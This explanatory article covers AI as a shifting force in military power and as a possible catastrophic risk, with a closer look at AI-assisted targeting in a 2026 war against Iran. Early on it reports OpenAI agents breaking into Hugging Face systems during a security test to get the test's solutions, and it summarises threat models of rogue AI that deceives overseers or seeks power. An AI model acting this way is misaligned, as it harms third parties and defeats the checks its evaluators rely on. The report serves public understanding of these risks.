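# Artificial intelligence as a military game changer and a possible catastrophic risk to humanity

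## What the two claims say and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required human thought, such as translating a document, finding a tank in a satellite photograph or writing a computer program. Two claims about AI now shape defence planning, financial policy and diplomacy. The power claim is that AI is changing the balance of power, meaning each state's military, economic and financial strength relative to other states. The catastrophe claim is that AI could cause a disaster for all of humanity, through war between nuclear-armed states, through deliberate misuse, or because people lose the ability to correct or stop the systems they have built.

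Either claim could be true while the other is false. Suppose AI lets one country's army find and strike targets faster than its rivals can and lets its firms grow faster, while the software does what its operators want. The ranking of states changes, but nothing threatens humanity. Now suppose every major power gets equally good AI within a few months of the others. The ranking stays the same, but a small group could still use a widely available model to help design a pathogen, and a system its makers could not control would endanger everyone, including the state that built it.

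The two claims also rest on different evidence. Wars, arms budgets and output figures bear directly on the power claim, and analysts can revise their view of it year by year. They can also disagree about whether AI would widen the lead of the strongest states or help weaker ones catch up. The catastrophe claim concerns something that has not happened, so it rests on arguments about how it could happen and on smaller incidents that may or may not be early examples of the same mechanisms. A government that believes both claims faces a dilemma, because slowing down may hand the lead to a rival and hurrying may raise the chance of catastrophe.

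### The technology and its vocabulary

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. These are AI models that answer questions, write and reason in words, and developers train them on very large amounts of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers have to test the model afterwards to find out what it can do.

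An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input, using tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or other agents. *When AI builds itself* describes how coding has changed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff copied short snippets of code out of chatbots. In 2025 and 2026, agents began to write and edit whole files, and they now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line.

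A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its maker cannot recall it or watch what people do with it. Open-weight models matter to both claims because they spread capability to states and firms that could not have built them, and make the same capability available to criminals.

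Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. No agreed test exists for either. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" more concretely, as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. This definition doesn't require a robot body, and it leaves open whether the system would have aims of its own.

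On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an "era". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new name applies to everything that US law already classes as AI. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, which includes an email spam filter. Researchers keep the narrower meaning of the term, so readers of American government documents from after that date have to work out which meaning the writer intended. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

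### Catastrophic, existential and latent risk

Thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe vary widely. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treated 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss as clearly enough and 10,000 deaths as clearly too few. Researchers at the Global Priorities Project later set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. California's 2025 law on frontier AI models, SB 53, applies the term "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Measured in people harmed, the highest of these thresholds is more than ten million times the lowest. In the dispute over AI and war, the term usually refers to many millions of deaths or the collapse of societies, which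 is near the top of that range.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts a catastrophe as existential if humanity could not recover from it, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints: the death of every human being, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, without any real influence over where civilisation goes or any realistic way to regain it.

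The endpoints are kept separate because each needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical path to disaster as a chain in which an AI-related hazard has serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or rebuilding fails too. Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. People live in scattered places under very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere. Disempowerment happens more quietly, as institutions hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

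A war that killed ten million people would just meet Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but fall far below a threshold of a tenth of humanity. It would not be existential as long as the survivors kept the means to rebuild. The First World War killed about that many soldiers, and Europe rebuilt. Such a war would very probably change the balance of power. Whether it supported the catastrophe claim would depend on what AI had done to start or widen it, and the use of AI by both sides would not be enough.

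A permanent worldwide dictatorship gives the opposite result. It might kill few people and so fall below every threshold based on deaths, yet Hendrycks and colleagues would call it existential because nobody could undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki's category of disempowerment fits it less neatly, since a human dictator is part of humanity and would still be in control. Whether the dictatorship counts as existential depends almost entirely on its being permanent. Dictatorships have so far ended in death, defeat or revolt, so anyone who argues that one could be permanent has to show what AI would change. Hendrycks and colleagues point to censorship and mass surveillance that could concentrate power irreversibly.

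A stock market crash is the easiest of the three to misclassify. The world's listed companies are together worth well over 100 trillion dollars, so a one-tenth fall in share prices exceeds the 10-trillion-dollar threshold on paper. But falling prices don't destroy factories and often recover, and Sienicki and Sienicki list even outright financial collapse among the events that do not by themselves imply extinction. A crash could still shift power between states if it ruined one country's banks and spared its rivals'. It becomes a catastrophe only through its consequences, such as a depression that leads to famine or war.

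Latent risk is a danger in the design or use of a system that stays hidden until something triggers it. The idea comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial and transport accidents. His *Human Error* (1990) distinguished the active errors of front-line operators, which take effect almost at once, from the latent errors of designers and managers, which can lie dormant for years until they combine with other faults and breach a system's defences. AI is an obvious possible source of latent risk. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that if essential institutions come to depend on the same models, their failures may become correlated. The tool would appear to work at each bank or ministry until an unusual input triggered the shared flaw in all of them. An army that adopts AI for speed could likewise become faster immediately but carry a hidden flaw for years.

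The concept of latent risk is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that something hides a danger and then say that a long record of safe operation doesn't count against the claim. James Reason had the advantage of studying accidents after investigators had identified the flaws and triggers behind them. A warning about latent risk in AI deserves weight to the extent that its author can specify the flaw and the trigger in advance.

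### Four routes to catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues, writing for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, sort the dangers into four groups by cause. The first is malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses AI to make a pathogen, release uncontrolled agents, or run propaganda and surveillance. The second is racing, a structural problem in which competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, even though this serves nobody's interest. It includes automated warfare, in which an accident can escalate before people have time to intervene. The third is organisational accidents, which can happen without malice or competition. They cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and their AI equivalents include a laboratory that leaks a dangerous model, fails to prevent its theft, or suppresses its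 staff's concerns. The fourth is rogue AI, where the cause lies in the technology itself. A system may pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, drift towards new goals, seek power because power helps with almost any task, or deceive the people who oversee it.

The scheme groups risks by cause and does not rate how likely or severe each one is. When Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2023, they wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk in it. A real event can fall under more than one heading. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026) that draws on OpenAI's account, the agents were taking part in an internal security test with some of the usual safeguards off, and they tried to get the solutions to the test. The attack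 counts as rogue AI because no human ordered it, and also as an organisational accident because of the missing safeguards.

### The public dispute of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked his own industry to slow down, though not to halt. His two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as the one in July, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. (Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend.) He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and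 that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned days earlier, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 13 September a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the critics were raising things that "won't happen", which affirmed the power claim and denied the catastrophe claim.

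The next day Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, then defined the hoax much more narrowly, as the idea that everyone will be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A person could agree with Johnson and still expect AI to help cause a war that kills ten million.

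Much of the argument that followed was about motive. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. China's state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The charge had some basis, because Amodei had also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China. Trump had interests too. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his financial disclosures for 2026 list millions of dollars of share purchases in companies with AI projects. These possible motives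 are good reasons to check each party's claims against other evidence, but they do not settle whether the danger is real.

On 23 September the dispute reached the United Nations Security Council, which had first met on the risks of AI in 2023. Amodei named two global dangers, misuse and loss of control, and said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

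The states did not all agree with the company heads. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said they were right. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to build new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and recommended open-source models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which had been the victim in July, disagreed with his fellow executives. He told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). That is, attackers may have better systems than the people they attack, and a few firms and states may have better systems than everyone else. In other words, Delangue sees the shift in power itself as the danger and stories about machines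 escaping control as a distraction from it.

Six days later Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord at the White House. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The controls are to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and to keep models from breaking into other systems, which is roughly what had happened in July. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump had now endorsed precautions against several things he had called a hoax two weeks before, though at the same event he repeated that whoever wins super intelligence wins. Amodei continued to defend both claims. In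 November Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but that the industry had to slow down enough to build it safely.

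## When a technology changes the balance in war

Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins assumes that AI can decide wars. People who study war disagree about that. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google whose companies make drones, calls the arrival of AI and drones in combat "the largest revolution in military affairs in history", according to Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues that drones have not fundamentally changed how wars are fought or how they end, and that only full autonomy might do so.

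Some of this is a quarrel over a word. In the 1990s American strategists argued about whether satellites and precision-guided bombs amounted to a "revolution in military affairs". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked at the Pentagon, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that the debate got stuck on what "revolutionary" meant. The term "military game changer" could easily go the same way. A usable definition is a technology that changes who can win wars or how forces must be built, and not only how fast armies do what they already did. Four questions make that testable:

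1. Does it change combat results, so that the side that has it wins fights it would otherwise have lost?
2. Does it change which states can afford to be strong?
3. Does it force armies to reorganise, either to use it or to survive it?
4. Does it change political outcomes, meaning who wins wars, on what terms, and which wars governments dare to start?

How a technology changes the balance in war can depend on who else has it. Horowitz (2018) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the machine gun helped attackers when only they had it. Once both sides in the First World War had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate in the trenches.

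### Tanks, carriers and nuclear weapons

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, although both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Most French tanks had no radio, but France could have fitted them. The bigger difference was that Germany had built armoured divisions that moved together with air support, while France had spread many of its tanks among the infantry. So tanks with radios changed combat results, but only for an army that had reorganised around them. Other armies found the change hard to accept. According to Scharre (2026), Lesley McNair, the commander of US Army Ground Forces, was still arguing in 1943 that the German success had been an aberration and that tanks should support infantry. Tanks did little to change which countries were powerful, because the states that could build thousands of them were already the industrial powers.

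The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it led the world in battleships, it used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields that could strike on their own. Carriers decided much of the Pacific War. They also reduced the number of strong navies, since only rich states can buy them and using them well takes more than money. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz attributes this to the difficulty of coordinating the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet.

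No one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so there are hardly any combat results to examine. They did change what a state needs in order to be strong. Payne (2018) observes in *Artificial Intelligence* that even a crude arsenal like North Korea's can deter far more advanced opponents. Armed forces also reorganised around nuclear weapons. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, became the dominant part of the US Air Force and arguably of the whole US military. The largest effect was political. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when both sides can retaliate after any attack, the loser of even a limited war could still destroy the winner, which makes war between nuclear powers very unlikely. If Jervis was right, nuclear weapons are the clearest game changer of the three on the fourth question, almost entirely because they kept governments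 from going to war.

### An engine or a new kind of strategist

Horowitz argues that AI is more like the internal combustion engine than a tank. It is an enabling technology that goes into many weapons and civilian products, so its military effect depends on how armies use it. In his adoption-capacity theory, an innovation's effect on the balance of power depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. An innovation that mostly takes money tends to strengthen states that are already rich. One that requires an army to change its main task, or to take status away from its most powerful officers, is more dangerous for the leading power, because a successful army has the least reason to change. Rankings shift when a rival makes the change first. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe could get railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was first to combine them.

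In 2018 Horowitz described two possible futures for AI. If the useful software came from commercial firms, it would spread quickly, no state would lead for long, and states would go back to competing on the number of weapons. If the decisive software had no civilian equivalent, such as programs that manage a whole battle, the advantage would stay with a few great powers. The evidence since then favours the commercial path. Scharre reports that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, though he thinks companies could stretch the American lead to as much as 18 months by holding back their most dangerous models.

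Horowitz also expected militaries to adopt AI first where it would disrupt them least. Project Maven, an American programme that began by using AI to sort drone video, threatened nobody's career. An experimental combat drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself threatened pilots' careers, and the Navy declined to fund it. The pattern has held. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) found that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026) likewise attributes the American shortfall to institutions rather than technology.

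Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, thinks AI could be more revolutionary than the atomic bomb because it could take over some of the decisions about when to threaten and when to back down. The bomb left those decisions to human beings, with their fear and pride. He expects a small edge in quality to be decisive, because a system that decides slightly faster and more accurately can dominate the battlefield. He also expects AI to favour attackers. They have the initiative, and machines may lack loss aversion, the human tendency to value what one has above what one might gain, which has always helped defenders.

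Both expectations now look less certain. If rival models are only months apart, an army would have to use its lead to win within months, but armies usually take years to field new technology. Payne also wrote before large language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up human biases from it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, relay a similar warning about AI in weapon systems. These objections don't undermine Payne's central point that strategy is no longer wholly human if software proposes the options, ranks them and sets the pace, even when a person signs the order.

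### Methods, judgment and speed

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that equipment explains much by itself. He gives more weight to force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has, including whether it spreads out, takes cover, defends in depth and coordinates its different arms. Opponents also tend to have similar equipment. Scharre cites Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992 the technological gap between the two sides averaged less than three years.

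In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle compared the war in Ukraine with the world wars. In 1943 alone, Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had owned at the start of the year, yet few people then called the tank obsolete. Many people did draw that conclusion when Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First, a real increase but one that took a century. Biddle relied on Ukraine's own estimate of Russian casualties, so if Ukraine overcounted, the increase was smaller. An analysis in War on the Rocks gives a similar explanation for the war's breakthroughs and stalemates. Attackers moved fast against thin or shallow defences and slowly against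 deep ones, and they used tanks in both cases.

Biddle's figures stop in mid-2023, and Scharre reports that drones have since replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties. This weakens Biddle's case without refuting it, because a new weapon can cause most of the casualties and still not change who wins. Armies can also be slow to adapt. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, gives the example of infantry crossing open ground. Defenders could fire an average of two shots at each attacker in Napoleon's time and about 200 by 1916, but armies needed three and a half years of war to change their tactics.

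*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes an economic argument about AI in war. A Georgia Tech account of the article lists four parts of a decision: data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, such as guessing that a blurred shape is a rocket launcher. This makes what people need alongside prediction more valuable, in this case good pictures of launchers and sound decisions about whether to hit one parked beside a clinic. Both are scarce in war. Enemies hide and deceive, and Steckler recalls that US Marines evaded an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

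If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, an army that relies on AI will depend more on its people, and its opponents will target its data. But their argument was about statistical prediction. Today's models can also draft plans and generate arguments for one course over another, so some of what counted as judgment in 2022 is becoming easy to automate too. The argument still holds for decisions about what a war is for and how many lives it is worth, because no amount of skill can settle those questions.

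Scharre worries about how much AI could speed up fighting. Armies are organized as units within units because a commander can direct only a few subordinates at once. Three or four squads make a platoon, and three to five platoons make a company. Software has no such limit and could coordinate thousands of drones that each move independently. People would set the goals and supervise, but they would leave the rest to machines wherever a split second decides who shoots first. Scharre fears that this reliance on machines could spread until the fighting moves too fast for anyone to follow, a point that Chen Hanghui of China's Army Command College has called a "singularity". Leaders could still choose to start a war but might be unable to limit or stop it.

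Scharre considers this unlikely in the near or medium term, and Steckler reports that drones in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot. The argument is still hard to dismiss, because the result could come about even if no army wants it, as long as each fears being slower than its rivals.

### Lanchester's square law

A simple model puts a number on the choice between better AI and more weapons. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised it during the First World War. Suppose that every unit on side A can aim at every unit on side B and the other way round. Each side then loses units at a rate equal to the enemy's number times the enemy's effectiveness:

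dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here A and B are the numbers of units on each side, and a and b are how many enemy units a single unit on each side destroys in a given time. If we divide one equation by the other and integrate, we find that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units.

A force of 100 advanced units with an effectiveness of 2 has a strength of 2 × 100² = 20,000, while 150 cheap units with an effectiveness of 1 have a strength of 1 × 150² = 22,500. The cheap force wins with a strength of 2,500 left, which is √2,500 = 50 units. To draw, the advanced units would have to be 2.25 times as effective as the cheap ones. A force outnumbered ten to one would need units a hundred times as effective. Doubling the price of a weapon halves the number a budget can buy, so the more expensive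 weapon has to be more than four times as effective to be worth buying.

This works against a state that hopes to beat many cheap weapons with a few advanced ones. But AI doesn't have to make weapons scarce, because software costs almost nothing to copy. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance for about 300 dollars per drone, according to Steckler. A side that puts good software into cheap weapons gains effectiveness and keeps its numbers. AI could also help a commander choose when to fight. If better information lets the 100 advanced units catch the cheap force in two separate groups of 75, the result is reversed with the same weapons. The advanced units beat the first group with about 85 units left and the second with about 66.

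The square law depends on its assumptions. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) explains that before machine guns and modern artillery, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful. Under that older rule, the advanced force wins with a strength of 200 against 150. Lanchester also assumed continuous fire, whereas missiles and drones arrive in salvos that defenders can partly shoot down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, wrote equations for salvos in which only the missiles that get through do damage. Suppose four ships can each stop three missiles, and two hits sink a ship. The ships can stop a salvo of 12, but a salvo of 20 gets eight missiles through, enough to sink all four. A weaker fleet that spreads out and fires first can therefore destroy a stronger one. Davis, a US Army colonel, concludes that troops facing cheap drones should stay scattered, gather briefly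 to take an objective, and scatter again.

Lanchester's equations also treat effectiveness as fixed for the whole battle, which Biddle denies. Enemies jam signals, dig in and change their habits. Real armies also run out of ammunition, and they usually retreat or surrender long before their last unit is destroyed. The model is useful for estimating how much quality must improve to make up for numbers in an open fight, but it is a poor way to predict who will win a war.

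### What would count as evidence

Evidence that AI changes combat results would have to include the side with better AI regularly beating equal or larger opponents, and continuing to beat them after they had had time to adapt. The second condition is hard to meet. Davis reports that in Ukraine each side often answers the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. Finding or striking more targets per day would not be enough, because that measures activity rather than combat results.

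AI could change which states can afford a strong military. Poor states might be able to hold off rich ones at a price they could sustain, or only states with vast computing power might be able to field forces that win. Analysts might not see either change coming because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Scharre wants the Pentagon to track its computing power, its data and its staff's use of AI models, but those figures would measure how much AI an army uses, not how well it fights.

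Reorganisation is easier to observe because it shows up in budget and promotion records. Money would move from crewed ships and aircraft to autonomous ones, and officers would reach the top through work on AI instead of through fighter squadrons. This is unlikely to happen quickly in peacetime. Steckler notes that the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. It would be clearer evidence if an army lost to an enemy with the same AI because it had not changed how it fought.

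The hardest test is whether AI changes political outcomes. A government would have to win a war, lose one or give way in a crisis for reasons that historians could trace to AI and not to money, geography or allies. The 2026 war against Iran has not met this test so far, since Steckler found that AI greatly sped up American strikes without bringing strategic success. But nuclear weapons had their largest effect by preventing wars, and AI might do the same. The first sign could be a government quietly dropping a territorial claim after seeing what a rival's systems can do.

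## AI in targeting: the 2026 war against Iran and earlier campaigns

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest test so far of AI for choosing targets. Most of that AI advised people and did not fire weapons itself. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) distinguishes automated weapons, which have some ability to select or attack targets, from decision-support systems, which give intelligence and plans to people who then decide. The main American decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir.

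Maven started in 2017 as Project Maven because drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Google was the first contractor, but it let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir later took Google's place, and Maven grew from a tool for watching video into a system for running a battle.

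### How a target moves through Maven

The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* lists the US Air Force's six steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an Iranian crew drives a missile launcher out of a tunnel and parks it beside a road.

Maven first needs data that show the launcher. It combines more than 150 inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes a single display that brings together feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text. Computer vision algorithms, trained on large amounts of aerial photography and video to pick out objects such as vehicles, then search the images. In this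 case, they would mark the shape beside the road as a possible launcher.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can then call up lists of radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior officers and sort them by strategic importance. The software also matches targets with weapons. In a demonstration described by Newsmax, Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting task, assessed the available forces and gave the commander options.

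A person has to approve the strike. Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have all taken part before a launch. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, said on the 12th day of the war that humans would "always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. After the strike, Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Because the new list depends on those reports, a mistake in them can send aircraft back to a wreck or take a working launcher off the list.

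During the war Maven also contained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which let many more people use the system because they could ask it questions in ordinary language. According to Georgia Tech, Maven's own algorithms identify potential targets, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Some press accounts give Claude a bigger role. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* exaggerates in calling it Maven's "brain", since Maven was finding vehicles in drone video years before Claude existed. Still, a ranking affects what a commander looks at first, so a model that only sorts targets can influence which ones the military strikes.

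### What the speed figures measure

The best-known official figures are for the number of targets struck. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which takes the larger figure from a CENTCOM fact sheet. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the 13,000 figure for the first month instead. Over 38 days, 13,000 targets is about 340 a day, which fits an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

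Cooper said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Of all the official claims, Conley's has the clearest link to who survives in combat. An aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 200 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the old warnings could arrive long after the crew had passed the danger.

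Companies and the press make stronger claims. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that targeting information that once took 12 hours now takes less than a minute, and that 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had required 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The staffing comparison comes from exercises, where no enemy was hiding or returning fire.

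The most reliable account may come from officials involved in a Pentagon investigation of a disastrous strike, who had no reason to advertise the software. They told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. That is compatible with the figure of seconds for a data search, because the two describe different parts of the kill chain. Neither covers the whole chain, since a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly the speed of an airliner and can take more than an hour to arrive.

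None of these figures shows how many targets the United States would have struck without AI. Planners had picked the first day's targets before the war began, and hitting a thousand of them took ships, aircraft and missiles that the country had spent decades buying. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. AI probably removed a bottleneck in staff work, but the evidence does not show that it accounts for the whole pace of the strikes.

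### 13,000 targets and no settled victory

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power outside its borders. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, by July Cooper was telling the Pentagon and the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* describes how American strikes also continued, despite a supposed ceasefire.

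Iran may well have far fewer missiles and ships than it had in February, which could count as "degraded." But attacks on tankers and foreign bases are the kind of power projection that Cooper said the campaign had reduced. His objective was at best partly met, and the war's political aims have not been achieved.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Feldstein told O'Connor that the targeting systems generate as many high-value targets as possible but don't address whether striking faster leads to strategic success. In May, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) had already called the war unique in the scale of both its AI and its asymmetric warfare, in which the weaker side avoids a contest of equal weapons. Iran only had to keep ships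 out of a narrow strait, not match 13,000 strikes.

It would be unfair to blame this on AI. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and O'Connor recalls that General Curtis LeMay and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made remarks much like Cooper's about the shortage of targets. But this history supports Feldstein's argument more than it weakens it. If a lack of targets was never what kept the United States from winning, a machine that produces more of them will not bring victory closer.

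### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The latest count, reported by Drop Site News and relayed in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), is at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among more than 150 dead.

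The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried, reconstructs what went wrong from interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows bright paint and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. The site was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for day one.

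People had several chances to catch the mistake. The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left little time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. Some CENTCOM staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

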